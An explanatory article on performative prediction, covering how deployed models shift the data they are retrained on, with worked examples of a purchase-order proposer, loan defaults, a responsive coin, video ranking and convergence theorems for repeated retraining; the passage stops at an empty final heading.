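# Performative prediction and feedback loops in AI systems that learn what to propose

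## How a model can change the data it learns from

Performative prediction occurs when deploying a predictive model changes the data it later receives. For instance, a bank's estimate of an applicant's default risk affects the loan's interest rate, which in turn affects whether the applicant defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named the phenomenon in machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues trace the word to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence, such as "I apologize", that carries out an act instead of describing one.

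A model's effect on its data matters mostly because organisations rarely train a model only once. They repeatedly collect new data while a model is in use and fit a new model to it, so the old model's changes to the data influence the new one. Hardt (2026) writes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that "the model moves the data", and gives credit scores, traffic estimates, online recommendations, chatbots and AI assistants as examples.

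### A proposer of purchase orders

An AI system at a wholesale food distributor might draft purchase orders, such as forty crates of lemons from one supplier and two pallets of rice from another. A system that drafts actions for a person to approve before they take effect is a proposer, and the person who approves or vetoes each draft is the reviewer. Similar products exist. GrubMarket has introduced an agent that prepares food distributors' purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (November 2026). The example here also assumes that an engineer retrains the system every month on the reviewer's verdicts. No published study appears to have followed a proposer that learns this way over many rounds. The example is meant to aid reasoning, and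 its numbers are invented.

The proposer contains a predictive model that estimates the probability that the reviewer will approve a possible order. The model bases its estimate on the order's features, which are the item, quantity, price, supplier and current stock. The engineer built the model from training data, a table of past orders with one row per order. Each row holds the features and a label, the outcome that the model should learn to predict. Here the label is the reviewer's verdict, 1 for an approval and 0 for a veto.

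Training searches for the model whose predictions best fit the labels, and the loss measures how badly they fit. With squared loss, a common choice, the loss on one row is the square of the gap between prediction and label. Suppose the model gave an order a 0.9 chance of approval. If the reviewer approved it, the loss on that row is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If she vetoed it, the loss is (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The training program adjusts the model's parameters (written θ), the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the average loss over all rows as low as possible. Much of the trouble with a proposer arises because an order with no row in the table contributes nothing to that average.

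A policy is a rule that turns predictions into actions. A simple policy is a threshold, such as submitting an order only if its estimated chance of approval is at least 0.7. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes threshold rules as the usual form in fully automated systems. The proposer's policy, called its proposal policy, is the learned rule for deciding what to propose and what to withhold. An order below the threshold is a withheld proposal, which the reviewer never sees.

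Now follow one month. The model scores 1,000 possible orders, and 800 of them clear the threshold. The reviewer approves 720 and vetoes 80. Fifty of those vetoes fall on large orders of fresh berries, because the distributor's cold room is small and berries spoil. She vetoes every large berry order that month. The records then look like this:

| Fate of the possible order | Number | Verdict on record | Sales result on record |
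|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted and approved | 720 | Approval | Yes |
| Submitted and vetoed | 80 | Veto | No |
| Withheld | 200 | None | No |

The engineer adds 800 rows to the training data. The 200 withheld orders are missing because nobody gave a verdict on them. The 80 vetoed orders have labels, but nobody will learn whether those goods would have sold.

The engineer then retrains, fitting a new model to the enlarged table and deploying it in place of the old one. Because the table now contains fifty large berry orders, all labelled 0, the new model estimates their chance of approval as near zero. Suppose the same 1,000 possible orders come up the next month. The policy withholds the fifty berry orders along with the earlier 200 and submits 750, of which the reviewer vetoes 30. The veto rate (vetoed proposals divided by all proposals submitted) has fallen from 10 percent to 4 percent.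 So far this is what everyone wanted, since the reviewer no longer spends time on orders she was always going to refuse.

In the third month the distributor builds a larger cold room. The reviewer would now approve large berry orders, but the policy no longer submits any, so no new rows with the label 1 appear and the model is retrained on the old vetoes. Smaller berry orders might provide some evidence of the change, if the policy still submits some and the reviewer starts approving them more readily. Without similar cases like these, the data don't show that she would now decide differently.

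### Shifts from outside and shifts the model causes

A dataset's distribution describes which cases occur, with which outcomes, and how often. A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on has a different distribution from its training data. The model's errors then tend to grow because its parameters were fit to a different mix of cases.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes exogenous shifts, which come from outside, from endogenous shifts, which the deployed model causes. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs, but a system that sorts patients by urgency may itself alter the pattern of arrivals. For the proposer, a frost that doubles the price of strawberries is an exogenous shift, while the disappearance of large berry orders from the log is an endogenous shift caused by the proposer.

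They also distinguish a covariate shift, in which only the mix of cases changes, from a concept shift, in which the relation between features and outcomes changes. Withholding the berry orders caused a covariate shift, because the reviewer saw a different selection of orders but judged any given order as before. The new cold room caused a concept shift, because an order with the same features should now get a different verdict. Neither shift would have done much harm alone, but together they did, because the covariate shift, which the model caused, had removed exactly the cases in which the concept shift would have shown up.

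Whether retraining fixes a shift also depends on what caused it. If the cause is outside the model, retraining on fresh data corrects for it, and deploying the new model does not change strawberry prices again. If the model is the cause, deploying the retrained model shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues observe that practitioners often regard repeated retraining as necessary to keep up with changing data. To make the data's dependence on the model explicit, they introduced the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that arises when the model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. This assumption is false for a proposer, since a bold model and a cautious one would produce different logs from the same warehouse in the same month.

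The basic version of the map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice must yield the same distribution. A reviewer who grows tired or learns from past orders would break that assumption.

An analyst can seldom tell from the log of verdicts alone which kind of shift has occurred. Large berry orders disappear from the log whether customers lose interest in berries or the policy stops submitting those orders. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as a list of what the policy withheld.

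### Three routes from output to data

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision affects: who enters the pool of cases, what those people are like, what the decision-maker measures about them, how their cases turn out, and which cases join the training set. Loops through the outcome and the training set matter most for a proposer. An outcome loop can run in two directions, so there are three routes to distinguish.

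A prediction can bring about its own outcome. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank rates an applicant as risky and charges more interest, and the higher payments raise the risk of default. Some borrowers may default who would have repaid at the ordinary rate. Their defaults enter the next training set without any record of which ones the higher rate caused. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes such a prediction from a merely accurate one by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a borrower would have defaulted at either rate, the bank's prediction was accurate but did not cause the default. The bank cannot observe whether this is so, because it sees each borrower at only one rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default for a given interest rate as a possible remedy. The bank can at least try this, since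 it has the rate on file.

A prediction can also prevent its own outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The navigation service shows a small country road as the fastest way home, and so many drivers take it that it jams. The forecast was reasonable given the traffic at that moment, but the drivers who acted on it made it false.

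Other decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. A hiring model learns only about the skills of candidates the firm hired. When the firm rejects an applicant, it never gets a record of her work, though her ability is unchanged. Pagan and colleagues describe the decision as a gate through which the features and label enter the data set only if the decision is positive. If they entered regardless of the decision, this loop would not exist. Police data have the same gate when officers register crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. The bank's remedy of adding the interest rate to a borrower's row has no direct counterpart here, because a rejected applicant has no row with an outcome in it.

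The recording route affects any proposer that withholds some of its options and learns only from verdicts, because only the options it submits receive verdicts. This requires no assumption about anyone's psychology.

The outcome routes can act on a proposer too, depending on people and circumstances. A reviewer who sees "95 percent likely to be approved" beside an order, or who has just passed two hundred drafts in a row, may approve an order she would otherwise have vetoed, so the prediction of approval helps to produce the approval. The opposite could also happen if the policy submits lemon orders because the reviewer tends to approve them, the warehouse fills with lemons, and she starts vetoing them. The strength of either effect is an empirical question and will surely vary between workplaces. Both effects, however, influence verdicts only through submitted orders. The reviewer's vetoes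 will correct a model that is too optimistic about lemons, but if the model is too pessimistic about berries and withholds every berry order, she has no orders to judge and cannot correct it.

### Forecasts that people react to

Social scientists studied the outcome routes long before machine learning. In a 1928 book, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, partly because data were poor and partly because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", in the translation given by Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*. He compared the forecaster's position to that of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, with no natural place to stop. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, also reports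 that Morgenstern contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions do not move the stars. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. His main concern was racial discrimination. White union members kept Black workers out of unions because they considered them strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little employment other than strikebreaking. Merton's evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking was that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted Black workers. He warned that such a prophecy sustains a "reign of error", since the prophet can cite what actually happened as proof.

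Two papers showed in 1954 that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the argument in its simplest form. Let R(P) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast P, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where R(P) = P and the published forecast comes true. The proof shows that such a forecast exists but not how to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster would need to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. In richer settings, such a forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in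 *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data. Machine learning developed without this literature and continued to treat the source of its data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into the field in 2020. They replaced the single public forecast with a model that makes a separate prediction for each case, and they let features as well as outcomes respond to it. They also assumed that whoever deploys the model generally does not know how the data will respond, and asked when ordinary retraining nevertheless settles on a model that further retraining would leave unchanged.

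## Retraining to a stable point

Perdomo and colleagues studied a mathematical procedure called repeated retraining, or repeated risk minimization. An engineer deploys a model with parameters θ, collects data from the resulting distribution D(θ), finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys them and starts again. In the idealised version, each round supplies unlimited data, so there is no sampling error, and each fit uses only the latest round's data.

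A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues also define a second standard, performative optimality. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, PR(θ), which is a model's average loss on the data it produces.

Stability and optimality compare a model with other models on different data. For example, a bank may deploy a strict lending model, and applicants may respond by paying down their credit cards. The strict model is stable if no other model would predict better for these applicants after they have paid down their cards. It is optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the applicants responding to that model. Under a lenient model, many applicants might not have paid down their cards. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is therefore much easier to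 verify. The bank can collect data under its current model, retrain and see whether anything changes. To verify optimality, it would need data from models it has never deployed.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each toss comes with a feature x of +1 or −1. The chance that the outcome Y equals 1 is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, and the model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θx. Here μ is the bias the coin would have regardless of the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast adds to it. Suppose Y = 1 is a default on a loan and x = +1 marks the riskier group of borrowers. When θ is higher, the model predicts more defaults in that group, so the bank charges those borrowers more, and more of them default. In this example ε is also the feedback strength b, which is how far the average outcome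 moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit.

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a bank that starts from θ = 0 predicts a 0.5 chance of default for everyone. The riskier group then defaults at a rate of 0.6, so the best fit is θ = 0.1. Once the bank deploys that model, its forecast of 0.6 raises the group's default rate to 0.62, so the next fit is θ = 0.12. Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ.

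| Model | θ | Prediction for x = +1 | Actual rate once deployed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.2500 |
| Round 1 | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.2360 |
| Round 2 | 0.12 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.2346 |
| Round 3 | 0.124 | 0.624 | 0.6248 | 0.2344 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.2333 |

The stable model satisfies θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125. Its forecast is exactly right when the bank uses it.

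If the true chance is p and the prediction is q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, and the second from the error of the forecast. Substituting the formulas for p and q gives PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at the optimum, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167.

Unlike the stable model, the optimal model makes a forecasting error. It predicts 0.667 for a group that defaults at a rate of 0.633, which adds 0.0011 to its loss. But its exaggerated forecasts also push the two groups' default rates further apart, and outcomes with rates closer to 0 or 1 are easier to predict. This lowers the first part of the loss from 0.2344 to 0.2322, which is more than the error adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce loss, which they call learning (fitting current data better) and steering (moving the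 data to where prediction is easier).

Retraining never finds the optimum because each round targets only gains from learning. Even a bank that began at the optimum would leave it. Its data would show a default rate of 0.633, and on those data θ = 0.133 would cut the loss from 0.2333 to 0.2322. But after the bank deployed that model, the default rate would fall to 0.627 and the loss would be 0.2340. Further rounds would bring θ back to 0.125 and the loss to 0.2344. Each round would improve the fit to the existing data but slightly increase the loss after deployment. The total increase here is under half a percent, but it is not guaranteed to be small in other problems.

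### Why retraining converges

Retraining converges in the coin example because a change in θ moves the best fit by only a fifth as much. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, with one condition on the data and two on the loss.

The data must change gradually as the model changes. If two models have parameters a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce may differ by at most εd. This difference is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other. A distribution map with this property is called ε-sensitive. When ε is 0, the model has no influence on the data, and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

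The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the model's parameters, which means it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as γ/2 times the squared distance from a fixed point. A larger γ means sharper curvature. This condition gives the loss a single minimum and excludes losses that are flat around the minimum, where many models fit about equally well and a slight change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

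The loss must also be β-smooth, meaning its slope changes by at most β when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. A smooth loss has no sharp corners where a tiny change in one record reverses the direction of training.

If εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the model's distance from the stable one is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original distance.

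The proof compares two models, θ and φ, a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd. Because the loss is smooth, the slope of the average loss at any given point differs by at most βεd between the two datasets. Retraining on φ's data returns the model that minimizes the average loss on that data, where the slope is zero. On θ's data, the slope at the same point is therefore at most βεd. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, that point lies within βεd/γ of the minimum for θ's data. So the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged.

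In the coin example, the forecast doesn't change x, so β can be measured on the outcomes alone, and β and γ are then both 2. The ratio is therefore 0.2, and the gap to the stable point shrinks fivefold each round, from 0.125 to 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001. A ratio of 0.9 would also guarantee convergence, but shrinking the gap tenfold could take 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly retraining.

The guarantee is weaker with finite samples. Perdomo and colleagues require εβ/γ to be below one half, and they show only that, with high probability, retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there. The number of records required in their proof grows exponentially with the number of variables per record, so the proof is little help in deciding how much data to collect.

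### When the conditions fail

Each condition matters. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case in which retraining fails, however weak the model's influence, because the loss is not strongly convex (bowl-shaped). The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, where ε > 0 measures the model's influence, and the loss is the outcome times the parameter. If θ starts out positive, outcomes are positive, and the loss is lowest at −1. Deploying −1 makes outcomes negative, which moves the lowest loss to 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although the model at 0 is stable.

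If outcomes respond too strongly to the model, retraining may have no stable point to converge to. With squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, each round replaces θ with 1 + εθ. When ε is 1, θ grows by one every round and no stable model exists. The next section covers ε ≥ 1.

Retraining can fail in a different way when outcomes change suddenly with the model. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A model at θ = 0 produces outcomes of 1, so retraining moves θ to 1. The outcomes then become 0, and retraining moves θ back to 0. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common in practice because people often act on thresholds, as when a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A proposer that submits only orders scoring at least 0.7 also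 uses a threshold. The effect should depend on how many scores lie near the cutoff. If few do, a small change in the model moves few cases across it, and the data as a whole may still respond gradually. If hundreds of near-identical orders score 0.69, a small change can cause all of them to be submitted at once.

When retraining fails to find a stable model, a cleverer procedure probably can't find one quickly in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even with squared loss and data that respond linearly. The result concerns the worst cases with many parameters, and particular problems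 may be easy. An engineer can also force the ratio below 1 by adding a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. A heavy enough penalty pulls every parameter to about zero, which makes the model stable but useless.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Their engineer retrains on the whole history of data, as the one at the food distributor does, but then picks one of the past models at random for each new case. If the loss is strongly convex and its slopes are bounded, this mixture becomes stable on average as the rounds accumulate, meaning that no single model would have done appreciably better on the data the mixture produced. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so even sudden jumps are allowed. In the example that flipped between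 0 and 1, the models trained on the full history get closer and closer to 1/2, which happens to be the optimum there, but in general the result guarantees only stability.

### A simulation with loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated bank. They used 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, each with ten features. About 45 percent of the records came from people who had defaulted. Applicants can adjust three features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The bank fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large parameters to make the loss strongly convex. Each applicant then shifts each adjustable feature by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. These shifts don't change whether the applicant defaults.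 The bank retrains on the altered records, and the cycle repeats.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to settle when ε was large. In a reduced version with two features, the researchers could plot the whole risk surface. Retraining ended close to the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. This is a very weak response, since the features have a standard deviation of one and a weight of 1 would move an applicant by only a hundredth of that. Retraining settled at some values outside the guaranteed range, so the condition looks far too cautious for this problem. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a later experiment on the same credit data that suggests the same conclusion. A small neural network took one training step per deployment and still reached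 a point that looked stable, even though its loss is not convex.

The simulation uses real financial records, but the researchers wrote the rule by which applicants respond and gave every applicant full knowledge of the model. It tests how well the mathematics describes what happens when its assumptions hold. It doesn't show how real borrowers behave, so a bank cannot use it to estimate its own ε.

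### Populations that respond gradually

In the original distribution map, the data distribution depends only on the deployed model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) instead uses a transition map, which takes the current distribution and the newly deployed model and returns the next distribution. In one version, a fixed share of the population adjusts to the new model each round while the rest stay as they were. An equilibrium is then a distribution and a model such that deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and no other model fits that distribution better.

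Retraining can fail in this setting even when it would succeed without memory. For example, with squared loss, ε = 0.6 and an outcome of 1 + 0.6θ, retraining from θ = 1 gives 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18 and approaches 2.5. If the previous outcome also carries over, the new outcome is 1 + 0.6 × (old outcome) + 0.6θ. Retraining sets θ equal to the old outcome, so each round replaces θ with 1 + 1.2θ. The sequence runs 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grows without bound.

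Brown and colleagues showed that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, which is stricter than the original condition. If a bank leaves one model in place until the population settles, a one-unit change in the model can eventually move the data by up to ε/(1 − ε) units, because each round's reaction feeds into the next. Substituting this long-run figure for ε in the original condition gives the new one. At ε = 0.6 the long-run response is 1.5, well above the limit. An analyst who measures the reaction in the first month after deployment may therefore conclude that the loop is safe when it isn't.

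One remedy is to retrain only after the population has adapted to the current model. Brown and colleagues tried this on the credit simulator with three groups of applicants, one reacting to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, waiting took fewer retrainings to converge but more elapsed time. At ε = 25, over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 percent more when it waited. The gap later closed, and because the groups began as identical copies of the same records, it came only from how soon each one reacted to a new model.

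### Stable models can be bad ones

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly and the loss is not very sensitive to changes in the data. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can guarantee little about performance. It gives an example in which retraining converges to a unique stable model that has the highest performative risk of any model.

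In an invented example, a shop chooses a promotional effort e between 0 and 1. Demand is 0.75e, and profit is effort times demand minus a cost of e²/2. The shop starts at full effort and sees demand of 0.75. If demand stayed there, the most profitable effort would be 0.75, so the shop cuts back. Demand drops to 0.56, and the shop cuts back again. Each cut would maximize profit if demand stayed at the level just seen, but actual profit falls from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08 and approaches zero, along with effort and demand. Full effort was the most profitable choice. In the theorem's terms, εβ/γ is 0.75, which guarantees convergence, but the shop converges to the least profitable effort. The bound on the distance between this stable point and the best effort is 1.5, which is uninformative because any two efforts differ by at most 1.

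The shop's final records contain no sign of the mistake, since zero effort is the best response when demand is zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces do not contradict it.

In another example, Miller and colleagues describe a setting where every model is stable because the average outcome for each person equals whatever the model predicts. Data collected under any model therefore match its predictions on average. They mention a student who stops studying after a prediction of a poor exam result. A school whose forecasts worked this way could retrain its model forever and find nothing to correct, whether it predicted high or low results.

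Retraining also can't correct the proposer's avoidance of large berry orders, because its log no longer contains any that could show the model is wrong. Stability concerns only the cases a model still encounters. A later section discusses unrecorded outcomes.

### Aiming for the optimum

Doing better than a stable model requires anticipating how the model will change the data. In the coin example, the bank can estimate this after its second deployment. The riskier group defaulted at a rate of 0.60 under θ = 0 and 0.62 under θ = 0.1. Dividing the change of 0.02 by 0.1 gives ε = 0.2, and the formula for the optimum then gives θ = 0.167. Ordinary retraining ignores this comparison because it treats each round's data as if they would have been the same under any model. The calculation assumes that the response is linear and that nothing else, such as a recession, changed the default rate between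 the two deployments.

Miller and colleagues turned this idea into a two-stage method. In the first stage, the bank deploys a series of randomly chosen models and uses regression to estimate how the data shift with the parameters. In the second, it searches on a computer for the model with the lowest predicted loss after the estimated shift. The alternative is to deploy slightly altered models and move toward those that perform better. This requires no theory of how the data respond, but it takes many more samples. The number of samples grows with the square of the number of parameters, while for the two-stage method it grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

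Both methods need a well-behaved performative risk, and a bowl-shaped loss does not guarantee this. Miller and colleagues proved that, under an extra condition on how the data respond to intermediate models, the risk is also bowl-shaped if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. Between the two limits, retraining is sure to settle, but possibly at a very bad point, as it did for the shop.

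Miller and colleagues compared the methods on the same credit simulator, running each 50 times. At ε = 0.0001, both methods that aim for the optimum were clearly more accurate than two versions of retraining by small steps. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million. At ε = 100, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining stalled after about 10,000 samples, and the trial-and-error method never became useful. Miller and colleagues read the first result as evidence that stable models perform worse even when the response is weak. That seems doubtful, because applicants barely move at ε = 0.0001, so stable and optimal models should be almost the same. Slow learning by the retraining methods may explain much of the gap. The result at ε = 100 is stronger evidence, although the simulator's applicants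 respond linearly, exactly as the two-stage method assumes.

The first stage is the hard part outside a simulator. ICLR Blogposts notes that organisations can see little of how a deployment shifts their data, and that deploying different models on different populations purely to measure the response would be unethical. It suggests focusing on cases where predictions affect only the outcomes, since ordinary decisions already generate some of the data needed. Plain retraining never experiments; in Brown and colleagues' terms, it only "exploits" the current data and never "explores" alternatives.

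Even a true optimum can be a bad outcome if the loss leaves out something that matters. In the coin example, the optimal model lowers its loss by raising defaults among the riskier borrowers from 62.5 to 63.3 percent. In the example with self-fulfilling predictions, the optimum is to predict zero for everyone. If the outcomes were exam scores, every student would score zero and the forecasts would be perfect. If the engineer judged a proposer only by how well it predicts verdicts, it could do equally well by submitting an order for one sack of rice a month, which the reviewer always approves.

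## Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The 2020 convergence theorem covers only data that respond weakly to the model, but a video site's decision to put a clip at the top of its home page may affect viewing more than the clip's quality does. Hardt asks what retraining does in such cases, assuming that some part of the outcome, called the stable signal, does not depend on the model. For a video, this might be the quality that would keep people watching wherever the site displayed it.

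### A recursion for strong feedback

Suppose the site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. In Hardt's model, a video's average watch time is αf* + bf, where f is the deployed prediction, f* is the stable signal, α > 0 is the signal's strength, and b is the feedback strength. If b is 0.5, raising the prediction by one minute raises the average watch time by half a minute.

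The engineer retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, where δ is zero or more. For a video with average watch time m, predicting a costs (a − m)² + δa², plus a constant for random variation. The slope of this cost is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Without a penalty, the best prediction is the average itself. With δ = 1, it is half the average. Since m is αf* + bf(t) while the model from round t is in use, the next prediction is

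f(t+1) = (αf* + b f(t)) / (1 + δ).

Setting f(t+1) equal to f(t) gives the fixed point, αf*/(1 + δ − b). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In the table, the starting prediction is 0 and αf* = 1.

| b | δ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
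| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 | Grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.156 | 1.367 | Settles at 2 |

In the last row, the error shrinks by a quarter each round, from 2 to 1.5, 1.125 and 0.844. Engineers usually add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty stops the feedback from making the error grow.

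The model in the first row ends up accurate, because a prediction of 2 produces an average outcome of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The model in the last row also predicts 2, but the average outcome is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, and further retraining will never close the gap. When b is 1.5, the original loss, without the penalty, has a stable point at −2, but retraining moves the prediction away from it, and watch time can't be negative.

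The penalized model can still rank videos correctly. If b is the same for all of them, every fixed point is the stable signal times the same number, so a video with twice the signal gets twice the prediction. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the order of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. The order is enough for a site that only sorts its videos, but a hospital that needs a patient's actual risk would have to correct the prediction first.

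Equal feedback is a strict condition. Hardt also lets b differ between cases, and each case has a fixed point that depends on its own b. With δ = 1, suppose a dull video has a signal of 1 and a b of 1.5, because people watch whatever plays next, while a better video has a signal of 1.2 and a b of 0.5. Retraining converges to predictions of 2 for the dull video and 0.8 for the better one, so the dull video ranks first. Prominence surely matters more for some videos than for others, so convergence alone is weak evidence that a ranking reflects quality.

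If only the ranking matters, the engineer can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the stable signal for any positive b that all cases share, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. But convergence is slow when feedback is strong. Each round multiplies his bound on the error by b/(α + b), so if the model's influence is 99 times as strong as the signal, halving the bound takes about 69 rounds.

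For yes-or-no outcomes, the same recursion can apply to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of yes to the chance of no. With a signal of 1, a b of 1.5 and no penalty, a forecast that starts at 0.5 rises in three steps to 0.73, 0.92 and 0.99. If a reviewer deferred this strongly to the approval scores she saw, the proposer would soon correctly predict her approval with near certainty.

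### Finding b from two updates

The engineer can estimate b before retraining converges, as the bank did in the coin example. Subtracting one round's equation from the next shows that each change in the prediction is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change. In the last row of the table, the first two changes are 0.5 and 0.375, so the ratio is 0.75. Multiplying it by 1 + δ = 2 gives b = 1.5. The engineer can then recover the signal, αf* = 1, and calculate the stable point of the original loss.

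This works even for the stable point at −2, which plain retraining cannot reach. It is consistent with the finding of Anagnostides and colleagues that stable models are hard to compute when influence is strong, because their hard cases restrict many interacting parameters to a limited range. Without such limits, finding a stable model when the response is linear only requires solving a system of linear equations.

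The method fails if the signal changes between rounds, as Hardt notes. If the signal in the example rises from 1 to 1.2 before the second update, the second change is 0.475 instead of 0.375, and the engineer estimates b as 1.9. Noise in small samples would cause similar errors, since the calculation assumes unlimited data.

Drift is less of a problem for convergence. If |b| stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, two sites that start from different predictions will end up with nearly the same ones, even if tastes keep changing. If tastes are seasonal, their predictions settle into a repeating cycle.

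### Cases that disappear from the data

Deployment also changes how often each case occurs. A site may show one video a million times and another a thousand times. In Hardt's model, this does not affect the best prediction for either video. Training minimizes the sum of the videos' losses, each weighted by how often the video is shown, and a positive weight does not change which prediction minimizes a video's loss.

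Multiplying the loss by zero removes its lowest point, because every prediction then has the same loss. Hardt therefore assumes common support, which means that the same set of cases has a nonzero probability of occurring in the data whichever model is in use. Under this assumption, deploying a model can make a case rarer but cannot remove it.

A proposer violates this assumption when it stops making a whole kind of proposal, such as large berry orders. The reviewer still has an opinion about those orders, so the stable signal exists, but the new data contain no verdicts on them. A larger δ would not help, because the penalty is an average over the same data and so gives the missing orders no weight either.

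Very rare cases can also cause trouble. If the distributor's log gains 800 rows a month, an order type that makes up one in 10,000 rows will appear about once a year. The model must also be flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately, or its simpler formula must be exactly right. Otherwise, common lemon orders may determine the prediction for rare berry orders. For a model that trains on one record at a time, Hardt adds the stricter condition that the features vary by at least a minimum amount under every deployed model.

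### Randomizing over a few models

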